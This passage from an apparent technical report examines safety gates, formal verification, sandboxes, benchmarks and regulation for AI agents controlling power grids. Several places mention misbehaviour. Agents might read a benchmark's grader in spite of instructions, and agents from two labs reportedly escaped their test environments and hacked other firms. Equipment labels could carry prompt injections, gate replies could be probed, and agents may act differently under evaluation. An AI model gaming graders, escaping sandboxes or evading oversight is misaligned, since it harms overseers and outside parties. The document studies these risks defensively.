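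Red Eléctrica (2025) explains that the calculations behind its daily checks always assumed that every plant would meet its obligations. Those obligations were loose for conventional plants. A plant had delivered its voltage service if 9 of 12 samples in an hour met the requirement, and the rule didn't specify how quickly the plant had to respond. Several plants fell short of even that standard on the morning of the blackout, although the panel did not rule on whether they had broken the law. Most renewable plants had no duty to respond to voltage. They instead had to keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to output, a requirement that EPRI calls unusual internationally.

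Operators had shunt reactors, large coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service, and staff had to connect the rest by hand. According to the panel, manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds.

Albustami and Taha propose a check that would cover this gap. For each relay i, it calculates the margin hᵢ between the present voltage at the relay and the voltage that trips it. If another plant disconnects and stops absorbing Q Mvar, then for a relay that acts at once the share of the margin used up is

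K = S · Q / (nᵢ · hᵢ)

where S is the voltage rise on the transmission side per Mvar lost. If K reaches 1, the relay trips and the calculation starts again with one plant fewer. Suppose the relay at 1.10 trips at 1.11, and S is 0.0001. Losing the 165 Mvar at Granada then gives K = 0.0001 × 165 / (0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 1.7, so the second plant disconnects too, although the transmission voltage rises only from 1.045 to about 1.06. The full method also models relay delays and fast voltage controls. Where the relay's settings are unknown, it reports insufficient data instead of declaring the plant safe.

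In simulations of four standard test grids and a 2,000-bus grid built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that caused a further trip within the relays' time window. But its designers knew in advance which kind of failure to look for. The method doesn't cover overheated lines, so it would have missed the start of the 2003 blackout in Ohio.

*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism. Some commentators had blamed a lack of inertia, so a rule requiring more heavy spinning generators might have seemed more urgent before the panel reported. A gate that enforced a minimum level of inertia could have refused many useful commands without addressing the cause.

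If an AI agent had proposed the same reconnections as the operators, a gate built from the rules of April 2025 would probably have approved them. EPRI notes that the regulations did not define an insufficient voltage margin or an excessive sensitivity of voltage to changes. The gate therefore could not have checked for either condition.

### When refusal does the damage

Refusing a command when the gate's information is uncertain still has consequences, because the grid keeps changing. Suppose an agent had asked to connect another shunt reactor at 12:32:30. If the voltage was rising by 15 kV every 30 seconds, a state estimate one minute old could have been 30 kV too low. A gate that required a reliable estimate would have refused the command and passed it to a human, who had too little time to act.

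Yet the gate wouldn't have needed an accurate voltage to see that the command would help. Say the true voltage was somewhere between 415 and 445 kV, the reactor would lower it by 5 kV, and the lower limit was 380 kV. The result would be between 410 and 440 kV, which is better than doing nothing if the voltage was too high and harmless if it wasn't. A gate could use this as its emergency rule:

approve a if v(f(x, a)) ≤ v(f(x, a₀)) for every state x that the data allow

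Here a₀ means doing nothing and v measures how bad a state is. The rule extends the comparison that Mashima and colleagues used for substations to cases where the current state is uncertain.

Load shedding is harder to write a rule for. In the simulated emergency, four rounds of it kept the grid from breaking up. On the Iberian grid, falling frequency triggered automatic load shedding, which failed to stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers reduces the flow on the lines, which raises the voltage. EPRI thinks the shedding may have made the overvoltage worse, and Enlit World, a trade publication, reports a similar suggestion in its coverage of the Spanish government's inquiry. No fixed rule that either allows or forbids load shedding whenever frequency is low would have been right in both cases.

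The reactors' role changed in the same way. Operators had to disconnect some of them because voltages were low during the oscillations, but those reactors were needed again minutes later.

The emergency rule has its own weaknesses. An attacker who can fake an emergency gets a more permissive gate. Someone also has to define v. Physics can be used to predict outcomes but not to decide which is worse, so that person has to judge, for example, whether cutting off 10 MW of customers is worse than overloading a line by 5% for ten minutes.

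### A specification that a machine has checked

In *Formally Verified ZTA Requirements for OT/ICS Environments with Isabelle/HOL* (2023), Nemouchi, Etigowni and colleagues at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) specified the control network of a small grid. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The microgrid has a generator, a utility connection, two loads and several breakers, along with the controllers, remote terminal unit (RTU), firewall, router and login server that manage them.

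The requirements came from NIST's guide to zero trust, a security approach that checks every request for access, wherever it comes from. The guide is written in ordinary English and addresses office networks more than power equipment, so the researchers rewrote one of its principles as a requirement for remote logins to the microgrid. Under this requirement, a person must authenticate and have the right privileges before logging in to the RTU, and the login steps must not leave any device in an inconsistent state. The researchers then translated the requirement into logic by hand and proved that the modelled system meets it.

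Nemouchi and colleagues call the step from English to logic the "formalization gap". The proof assistant can't check this step because it works only on the logic. The researchers close the gap with an assurance case, a structured written argument that the formulas mean what the English says. They also filled all the expert roles themselves, from power engineering to formal methods, so the same people wrote the requirements and judged the translation.

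Their rule for breakers shows how much depends on this step. In simplified form, it is:

|maximum current| > |measured current| ⇔ the breaker is closed

If "measured current" in this overload rule means the current through the breaker, it drops to zero as soon as the breaker opens, and the rule then requires the breaker to be closed. The rule would also forbid opening a breaker for maintenance. The paper omits some details of the full specification, which may resolve this. The proof alone wouldn't reveal such a problem, because the model lets the environment set the measured current to any value, whatever the breakers do. Nemouchi and colleagues state that verifying the physical components is outside the scope of their work.

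The method is useful for networks that change often. If an operation changes only one device, whatever the researchers have proved about the other devices still holds, so they can add a controller without redoing those proofs. This works because the model stores each device's data separately. It wouldn't work for power flows, where opening one line changes the flow on neighbouring lines.

### Language models as authors of constraints

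Writing specifications by hand is slow, and few experts can do it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes having large AI models draft the constraints and run-time monitors, which conventional tools then check. If a check fails, the tool returns the error or a counterexample, and the model tries again. Because nothing the model writes takes effect until it passes, the model needs no more trust than any other author.

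The proposal is a research agenda that draws on earlier projects, mostly on cars and drones. In one, a language model translates traffic regulations into a small formal language, and ordinary software turns the result into driving tests. Another starts from accident reports instead of regulations. A similar tool could use the Iberian final report to suggest a limit on the voltage at each plant's relay, which engineers could test against recordings of the event.

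The tools can check a draft's grammar and units, and whether any behaviour can satisfy it. They can also compare it with a source that is already formal. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a draft can be consistent and still miss the intended requirement. Suppose a language model turns the nine-minute rule for line 2–3 into:

whenever the flow exceeds 100 MW, it must return to 100 MW or less within nine minutes

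The formula is consistent and easy to monitor. It also permits the line to carry 60 MW, then 120 MW for eight minutes, 99 MW for one, and 120 MW for another eight. Every overload ends within the allowed time, but by the heat equation above, the wire reaches 86°C on a 25°C day. A tool could find this counterexample if it had the heat equation, but not if it had only the English sentence and the formula. An engineer who saw the sequence would probably notice the problem at once, so showing people unexpected behaviour that a draft permits may be more useful than showing them the draft.

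### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

The difficulty of writing complete constraints is central to a wider argument about AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024), Dalrymple and colleagues called for AI systems with three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the world model. *TwinGridShield* has the same three components on a small scale. Its DC power flow is the world model, its safe set is the specification, and its release rule is the verifier, which checks one command at a time.

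Critics such as Andrew Dickson (2024) answer that nobody can make the world model and the specification good enough. On this view, proofs give certainty only about these symbolic descriptions, and the danger lies in what they omit.

The Iberian blackout partly supports this objection. The written specification contained no rule about relay margins, and some of the data a world model would have needed didn't reach the control room. Even the investigators had trouble getting complete records from distribution companies and generators. However, Red Eléctrica reports that panel members from other organizations simulated the event and found that the blackout would not have happened if certain conventional plants had absorbed more reactive power. Existing models could therefore represent the physics of what went wrong, given the right data.

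One reply to Dickson is to prove less. Zheng and colleagues want to verify the parts of a system whose correctness people can state precisely, rather than a whole large AI model, and to use monitors and a simple fallback controller for the rest. Another reply is to include uncertainty in the world model, as Albustami and Taha do by working with ranges of possible relay settings. Both replies are convincing for a named hazard, such as overloaded lines, on a well-measured grid. Neither offers a way to show that the list of hazards is complete, and on that point Dickson's objection stands.

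The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025, when Dalrymple was programme director, ARIA announced a change of course in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General-purpose AI had improved so quickly that ARIA no longer saw a need to develop specialized models for the task.

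Ammann describes the resulting changes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand and moved its £18 million to open-source tools for writing and checking formal models. It also concluded that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The applications now start with cybersecurity. Dickson's objection is weakest there because a program's code is much closer to its mathematical model than a power grid is to its own. The programme ends in late 2027.

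Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. The plan therefore funds tools that reveal hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and research on how the people affected can help decide which risks are acceptable. It also calls for specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, the comparison a grid gate needs in an emergency.

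Possible applications still include power grids, for example in dispatch and transmission planning. Ammann warns that directly proving that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be infeasible, and suggests training a second network to produce a certificate, like the Lyapunov functions described earlier, that a small program can check.

The programme's grid project is SAGEflex at the University of Oxford. It studies ways for many learned controllers to manage electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries together. University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* estimates that these devices could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the project aims to build a graded set of test problems and a platform for training and comparing controllers, and to extend that platform to ARIA's gatekeeper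 method. Its results so far include a training method that accounts for network limits and a study of how AI data centres could help stabilize the grid's frequency.

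## What do sandboxes and test ranges add to formal checks?

A formal check can only find violations of rules that somebody has written down. Running the whole system under realistic conditions can expose problems nobody thought of, such as control messages that arrive too late. Tests also show whether an agent is useful. An agent that always proposed doing nothing would rarely fail a formal check, but it wouldn't help operators.

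### Three meanings of "sandbox"

Engineers use the word "sandbox" for three different things, and a system can have one without the others.

| Sandbox | Purpose | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated copy of the grid | To try one command before the real grid carries it out | A command that overloads a line in the model | Harm that the model doesn't show |
| Isolated computer | To confine the agent to certain files, programs and connections | An attempt to reach equipment directly | A harmful command sent by a permitted route |
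| Test range | To try the whole system before anyone relies on it | Faults in how the parts work together | Situations nobody staged |

The twin inside a gate is a simulated copy, and its results need careful reading, especially when it simulates the seconds after a command. *AgentiGrid* (2026), which describes an agent for grid studies, points out that a completed simulation doesn't show that the grid is stable, because the program may have calculated growing swings until its time was up. A failed simulation may indicate real instability, but it may also result from a numerical problem, a wrong parameter or bad starting values, according to *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026). A gate therefore has to test the simulated voltages and frequencies themselves.

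An isolated computer protects everything outside it from the agent. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) needed isolation because an agent with free access to files could find the program that grades it and test its answers there, even if given written instructions not to look. The benchmark therefore removes the answers from each task and runs the agent in a separate place with no link back to the grader. An agent that searched the whole disk could still find the grader, so Trashchenkov recommends stronger isolation for competitive use.

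In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and hacked other firms, according to two reports on the European Commission's inquiry: Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) and Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A laboratory that tests agents on control equipment should therefore keep the test network physically separate from any live network.

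A test range can show that a system fails, but it takes many tests to show that failures are rare. If each test independently fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that fewer than one command in 10,000 is harmful, a laboratory needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even then, an attacker can look for conditions that the tests didn't cover.

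### From simulation to the live grid

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to start with rough, quickly repeatable simulations on test equipment, and to make the tests more realistic as the system matures. Operators can split the final move to the live grid into two steps, shadow operation and staged release. In shadow operation, the agent receives live data and proposes commands, but nothing carries them out.

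| Stage | What is real | What the added realism can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only the AI system | Bad decisions |
| Virtual controllers | The control programs, running on ordinary computers | Commands that a controller rejects or misreads |
| Hardware in the loop | Some of the equipment and its data links | Delays, lost messages, devices that differ from their models |
| Shadow operation | The live data | Faulty readings, out-of-date records, unusual demand |
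| Staged release | Everything, but with limited authority | The effects of the agent's own commands |

Virtual controllers can't show how a worn breaker behaves, but they save time when physical effects don't matter, for instance when engineers only want to know whether a remote terminal unit accepts a command.

Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a project that took an AI controller from simulation to the field. The controller coordinates batteries, solar inverters and other devices to keep voltage steady. After trying it in simulation, the team connected commercial inverters and battery hardware to a computer that simulated the rest of the grid in real time. Engineer Rachid Darbali-Zamora explains that simulations don't really capture communication problems. With hardware in the loop, the team could see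 how the controller performed when messages arrived late or data links slowed down.

A small example shows why a delay matters. Suppose the voltage at a bus is 2% too high, and a controller removes the whole deviation in one step. With fresh readings, the deviation is gone after that step. If each reading is one step old, the rule becomes

next deviation = present deviation − previous deviation

If the first two deviations are 0% and 2%, the next six are 2%, 0%, −2%, −2%, 0% and 2%, and the cycle repeats forever. The controller would appear perfect in a simulation that leaves out the delay.

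The Sandia team then tested the system at two sites in Lubbock, Texas, one of them a small grid that includes a data centre. They ran it for one full day and left it off for another. The voltage there typically runs about 5% above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target. Sandia gives no figure for the improvement, and differences in weather or demand between the two days could account for some of it.

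Shadow operation would use far more live data at little risk, but it can't show the results of a sequence of commands. In the earlier example, a command opens line 1–3 for repair two hours before demand at bus 3 reaches 110 MW. The line stays closed in shadow operation, so the live data never show the overload the command would have caused. Engineers can simulate what would have happened, but the result then depends on the model again.

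Staged release tests the consequences directly. A utility might let an agent adjust the voltage of one solar plant by small amounts before allowing it to switch lines. But small adjustments in calm conditions provide little evidence of how the agent would act in a storm. Test results can also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues note that an update to a language model that runs on its developer's servers can change an agent's actions even when the task stays the same. After such an update, the utility would have to repeat at least some of the earlier stages.

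### Letting a language model play the grid

Realistic test environments take a lot of work to build. ToolEmu, a 2023 research project, reduced that work by using a language model to simulate an agent's tools. If the agent tried to delete a file, for instance, the model wrote the reply a real computer might have given. This let researchers test risky situations without programming each tool.

Having a language model invent the system's replies suits tests for mistakes that are visible in the text, such as an agent deleting files without asking. It suits power grids much less well, because the invented replies may not obey the laws of circuits. If an agent opens line 1–3 while bus 3 needs 90 MW, line 2–3 has to carry all 90 MW. A language model might reply "70 MW". If the line's limit is 80 MW, the test would then pass a command that overloads the line. A physics simulator calculates the flow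 correctly, provided that its data are correct.

Trashchenkov argues that a language model grading an agent's answer tends to reward fluent explanations, even though an answer that reads well can still cut off power to the wrong part of a network. Trashchenkov's benchmark therefore ignores the agent's explanation and recalculates the physical result. Its 41 types of task include fault currents, relay settings and battery schedules. An answer that breaks any hard limit scores zero. About half of the grading programs use exact formulas and the rest use simplified models. None yet runs a full power-system simulator.

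A calculated grade can also be wrong. In one task, three agents had to find the damaged section of a line from customer complaints and indicators that register a fault current. All three named the same section, and the grader marked them wrong. The mistake was in the grader, which used the false rule that an indicator just beyond the damaged section would register the fault. The benchmark's self-test missed this because its reference solution came from the same code, much as *TwinGridShield*'s labels came from the same model as its gate.

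When all agents fail in the same way, Trashchenkov now treats it as a sign that the test may be faulty. This isn't conclusive, because in another task all three agents made the same mistake and the grader was right. The method also becomes less useful as tasks get harder and agents make more real mistakes.

### How agents score on grid studies

PowerAgentBench is a pair of benchmarks that test whether agents can carry out studies with real engineering tools. In the pilot for *PowerAgentBench-SS*, the agent looks for the worst pairs of simultaneous line or transformer failures on a 39-bus grid. The grid has 46 candidate branches and therefore 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs. The agent may simulate only 80 of them and then reports the 20 it considers worst. A hidden program simulates all 1,035 and calculates

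score = (true worst 20 that the agent both simulated and reported) / 20

The agent gets no credit for a correct guess that it never simulated. The table shows averages over eight patterns of demand and generation, and the first row uses 50 random trials for each pattern.

| Method | Score | Severity of the worst pair found, compared with the true worst |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8% | 93% |
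| Script that starts with the most heavily loaded branches | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 90% |
| Command-R | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 83% |

GPT-5.5, the best language model, did worse than a simple script that used a ranking available to every agent. The ranking lists the pairs by how heavily loaded their branches are, and GPT-5.5 could have matched the script by simulating the first 80. Command-R simulated 13% of the worst pairs but lost most of its points because it submitted a report in only one of its eight runs. The last column is a weaker measure of skill, since even random choices usually include one very severe pair.

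The task also allowed the language models to reduce the overloads, but none of them tried. A script that shifted generation cut the average severity by 7.7%. All these calculations use DC power flow, so they don't assess voltage.

The limit of 80 simulations is artificial on such a small grid. Simulating all 1,035 pairs would take about a minute at most, even at the DC speeds measured on the much larger Polish grid. But a grid with 3,000 branches has about 4.5 million pairs, so somebody has to choose which ones to study. If a control room let GPT-5.5 choose the pairs for a gate to check, and the model did as well as in this test, the gate would miss 14 of the 20 worst pairs on average, even though its proof would hold for every pair on its list.

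Agents did better on the two tasks about the seconds after a disturbance. Zhang and colleagues first gave them a simulation model of a solar plant that failed all eight quality tests because its control settings were far too strong. The agents could change four numbers and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired the model in all ten runs, typically on the first attempt, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 repaired it in nine. The task was easier than most real repairs because the agents could change only the numbers that were faulty.

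The other task was to rank ten short circuits by danger, simulate the worst three, and test equipment that might keep the grid stable. The most dangerous one lasted 160 milliseconds, but three others lasted longer, so sorting by duration wouldn't have worked. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, Haiku 4.5 in seven, and a small Qwen model in none. Haiku and Qwen mostly failed at operating the simulation software rather than at judging the short circuits.

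A model with a true success rate of 75% would have about a 1 in 18 chance of succeeding in all ten runs, so a perfect score is not conclusive. All the runs also used the same ten faults and a prompt that set out the work in seven steps. Tasks that are more open-ended remain difficult. In *PowerBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, leading models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled when they had to analyse several. Many of the failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed.

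### Test facilities in the United States

Public benchmarks use small grids and published cases. Several US national laboratories are building places where utilities and vendors can test their own systems.

CESER (2026), the US Department of Energy's office for energy security, announced the Mjölnir testbed in April with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Users upload an AI model, and the testbed runs various attacks on it to estimate how likely it is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how it performs after a failure or a break-in. Because the testbed runs the same attacks on different models, a utility can compare them before buying.

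Stormbreaker, which CESER (2026) announced in July, extends Mjölnir to language models and agents. CESER argues that ordinary benchmarks vary only the model, while an agent's performance also depends on its instructions, prompts, tools and surroundings. Stormbreaker offers two methods for studying these effects.

**Configuration transfer** changes one or more of these parts while the rest stay the same. In Trashchenkov's benchmark, the language model GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 out of 1 when it was run through a program called OpenCode and 0.44 through another called Aider, though each figure comes from a single run. A utility that bought the model because of the higher score could get much worse results with its own software. The number of combinations makes testing difficult, since three models, four prompts, five sets of tools and ten grids make 600. Changing only one part at a time takes fewer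 tests, but it can miss a prompt that works well with one tool and badly with another.

**Limit discovery** makes a situation steadily harder until the model fails. Testers might start with one line out of service and remove more until the agent proposes a command that overloads the grid. The result is useful only if testers know what makes a situation harder. In Xia's experiments on false data, a switch recorded in the wrong position was a larger error than a solar plant recorded on the wrong phase, but it was easier to detect. A test that only increased the size of the error could therefore start above the dangerous range and miss it.

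Idaho National Laboratory can add real high-voltage equipment. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes the laboratory's voluntary programme, Testing for AI Grid Resilience, which is modelled on an earlier one that looks for security weaknesses in industrial control systems. At the programme's first workshop, many vendors acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI products. The laboratory and its industry partners then started the AMARANTH project to work on AI safety and resilience.

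Idaho's test grid operates at up to 138 kilovolts, and engineers can put it under stress without endangering customers. Such tests could reveal a wrongly set relay or a breaker that opens late, which a simulation would miss if its model assumed that both worked properly. But one site can't physically reproduce an event like the Iberian blackout, which involved plants in several provinces and power swings between countries. Engineers would have to simulate most of it, even if they connected real equipment to the simulation.

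Pacific Northwest National Laboratory also announced plans in July to try Amazon's AI tools on emergency scenarios in its grid operations centre (PNNL, 2026).

As of early December 2026, Mjölnir, Stormbreaker and TAIGR appear to have published no test results for any AI system. Their announcements describe what the facilities can measure but don't yet show how safe any product is.

### Keeping the agent out of the control network

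Once a system is in use, operators can still confine the agent. CISA and its partners encourage designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access to that network. In practice, a server inside the control network copies measurements to an outside database, which the agent reads.

Some sites enforce the direction of data flow with a data diode, a link that can physically carry data only one way. For example, the sending end may have a light source and the receiving end only a light sensor. The receiving end can't request a lost message again, so the data need time stamps and sequence numbers to reveal gaps.

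When people or programs outside need to reach a device inside, the agencies want the connection to go through the site's existing intermediate zone or a jump host, a guarded computer between the two networks. A user logs in to the jump host, which opens a separate connection to the permitted device. The jump host can record the session and close the connection when the work is done, so an attacker who later takes over the user's computer doesn't find an open route.

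A one-way link stops the agent from sending anything into the control network, but the data coming out can still carry harmful text. For example, an attacker who can edit an equipment label in that network can put a prompt injection in it. As long as the agent only gives advice, the worst result is bad advice, which an operator may notice.

An agent confined in this way can't act on the grid. For it to issue commands, someone has to open a path back into the control network, which also gives the attacker's text a possible route to a breaker. An operator who copies the agent's proposals into the control system without checking them opens the same kind of path.

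Engineers can restrict which messages pass over the link between the agent's computer and the control network. On a grid with 20 branches, a link that accepts only "open branch" and a branch number can carry just 20 different messages, whereas an ordinary network connection could carry any program. An attacker can't install software through the restricted link but could still open the wrong line, so the gate still has to check each command's physical effect. The gate belongs on the control-network side, where someone who takes over the agent's computer can't alter it.

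The gate's reply also crosses the boundary. A list of broken limits, like the one *TwinGridShield* returns, helps an agent repair its plan, but an attacker could use it over many attempts to find the most damaging command the gate still accepts.

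## What do regulators and safety standards require before AI may control infrastructure?

Companies already let AI control some physical equipment, mostly on narrow tasks where a conventional controller can take over. Few binding rules directly address AI control. Most of the guidance that applies to utilities is either voluntary advice or general standards that predate LLM agents.

### Where AI advises and where it acts

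In 2018, Google described one of the best-known early cases, in which neural networks ran the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient ones within its safety constraints. The AI system then checked each command against a list of constraints written by the data centre's operators, and the local control system checked it against its own list. Operators could return to ordinary control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%, and said it had deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used.

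An earlier version only made recommendations, which staff carried out by hand. Cooling also suits this kind of control because a room takes minutes to warm up, which leaves time to notice a mistake.

At a Japanese chemical plant now owned by ENEOS Materials, a controller trained by reinforcement learning ran a distillation column for 35 days in early 2022. The company adopted it permanently in 2023. Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, reports that steam use was about 40% lower than under manual operation. The AI ran only that column and sent its commands through the plant's existing control system, though people sometimes call this an autonomous chemical plant.

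Grid operators mostly use AI for advice. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electric load, describes two current uses in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One tool forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other flags unusual market prices. Neither sends commands to equipment. ERCOT hopes that AI will eventually improve real-time control, but describes large language models as supporting tools that need expert oversight. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, was similarly cautious. Its *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI will take time to reach its potential.

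Smaller companies are experimenting too. Stewart and colleagues describe VoltWrite, a private generative AI platform that Dairyland Power Cooperative offers to other rural cooperatives. In one use, it supports field inspectors wearing augmented-reality glasses. Automatic rerouting at Entergy Louisiana goes further because it changes the grid without waiting for a person. As of early December 2026, no transmission operator appears to have announced an LLM agent that switches lines without human approval.

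### What the security agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies is the most specific official advice on AI in operational technology. The agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies use "safety" to mean preventing physical harm to people and property. The guidance therefore advises against using an LLM to decide whether a boiler's pressure is acceptable, but not against using one to draft a maintenance plan.

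They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should set the thresholds for reverting in advance.

Reverting to the conventional controller is safe only if that controller can handle the system's state at the time of the switch, so the thresholds have to trigger early enough, as in the Simplex design.

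The guidance is voluntary. It also states that international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

In May 2026, six agencies added advice on LLM agents in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. They say a person should approve any high-impact action beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The document focuses on office IT and refers readers to the December guidance for operational technology.

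Some of its advice fits a grid well. The agencies warn against checking an agent's permissions only once, at startup, because an attacker could exploit an outdated approval. On a grid, an approval to open line B can also become unsafe within minutes when the flow changes. The agencies also recommend that redundant agents check one another's outputs, but this would add little protection on a grid if all the agents read the same false state estimate.

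Another recommendation is to sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility is hard to judge on a grid. An opened breaker can close again within a second, but if opening it overloads other lines and their relays disconnect them, closing it may not restore power.

### Functional safety and integrity levels

Industrial plants have a much older set of rules for equipment that must prevent accidents. The main international standard, IEC 61508, covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Power grids rely mostly on their own reliability standards, but the method in IEC 61508 is useful for judging an AI gate.

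The method starts with a hazard and determines how much a protective function must reduce the risk. Suppose an AI controller lets a water tank get too full once a year, and a separate shut-off device closes the inlet valve. If the device fails once in every 1,000 such emergencies, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years.

This calculation is valid only if the shut-off device is independent of the controller. If both read the same level sensor, and the sensor sticks at a low reading once in 20 years, the tank will overflow about once in 20 years, however reliable the rest of the device is. IEC 61508 therefore requires designers either to keep ordinary controls independent of the safety function or to treat them as part of it. Unless designers build the ordinary controls to the safety standard, they must also assume at least one dangerous failure of those controls per 100,000 hours, or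 about 11 years.

A utility can therefore use an AI controller without proving it safe, as long as an independent system provides the protection. Sha used the same reasoning to pair an unverified controller with a verified one.

The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). The table shows the limits for functions that have to act no more than once a year. Each occasion on which a function has to act is called a demand. The last column shows how many representative demands in a row a function must handle without failure to demonstrate the limit by testing alone, at 95% confidence.

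| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Demands without failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) also requires a disciplined process for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing the software, so a low failure rate isn't enough. Xia's gate with smart meters and a trial step had 3% unsafe approvals under false readings, which would meet the limit for SIL 1, but 12% under wrong phase records, which would not. Rates could be lower in ordinary use, because Xia tested only requests near the voltage limit.

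### How the standards treat AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 says little about AI. Its table of software techniques lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. The entry covers only fault correction, and a developer can still use AI for that purpose by justifying the choice.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II technology can't fully meet them, but developers can identify additional methods that make up for the gaps. Class III covers technology for which no sufficient set of methods is known. A small neural network with a proof about its outputs might qualify for Class II, while an LLM that reads free text would very likely fall into Class III.

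The report also classifies AI by how closely it is tied to the safety function. The AI may make decisions within the function, help engineers develop it, affect it only indirectly, or have no effect on it. An agent that submits commands to a gate affects the safety function indirectly, because each unsafe command places another demand on the gate.

How often a gate receives unsafe commands can matter as much as how reliably it blocks them. If a gate misses one unsafe command in 1,000 and receives one a year, it lets one through about every 1,000 years. If a faulty or hijacked agent sends three unsafe commands a day, the same gate lets through about one a year. The table above no longer applies at that rate, and IEC 61508 instead limits dangerous failures per hour. One failure a year is about 0.0001 per hour, ten times the upper limit for SIL 1, the least strict level. A utility should therefore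 disconnect an agent that keeps proposing unsafe commands, even if the gate has blocked every one so far.

TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

### The arithmetic of evidence

The numbers in the last column of the table come from the previous section's formula for n successes in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failure on each demand. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

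n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For p = 0.001, n is 2,995. If one failure occurs during the tests, the same confidence takes about 4,700 demands.

Real emergencies are too rare to provide this evidence. A function that has to act once a year would take 3,000 years to face 3,000 demands, or 30 years across 100 identical installations. A simulator can produce that many in an afternoon, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. An agent that acts every five minutes makes 3,000 decisions in about ten days, but most of them are routine, and decisions made minutes apart, when the grid has barely changed, aren't independent.

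The tests must also contain the same mix of situations as real use. Suppose 1% of real demands occur during storms. A representative set of 3,000 tests then contains about 30 storm cases. If the system handles all of them correctly, the tests show only that it fails in fewer than about 10% of storm cases. An operator who cares most about storms needs 3,000 storm cases to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 during storms.

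LLM agents make this harder. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an agent may change its behaviour during an evaluation, which would make even a realistic set of tests unrepresentative. The count must also restart after a model update unless the operator can show that the earlier results still apply.

### What a proof can replace

The chance that a gate approves an unsafe command has an upper bound with two parts:

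P(unsafe approval) ≤ P(an assumption is false) + P(unsafe approval, given that all assumptions hold)

A correct proof makes the second part zero for every command and state it covers. It removes the need to run 30,000 tests to check that the release rule works as intended, and it remains valid when the agent is updated. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends them at SIL 4.

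The proof doesn't reduce the first part. A sensor can fail, a line rating can be out of date, and an engineer can connect a laptop that bypasses the gate. If any of these happens on one demand in 100, the proof can't support a claim of one failure in 1,000.

Operators still need measurements to estimate how often the assumptions fail, but these are easier to collect than data on dangerous demands. A utility can compare predicted and measured flows after every ordinary switching command, including commands from people. If 3,000 independent comparisons all stay within the gate's margin ε, the utility can be 95% confident that larger errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparable cases.

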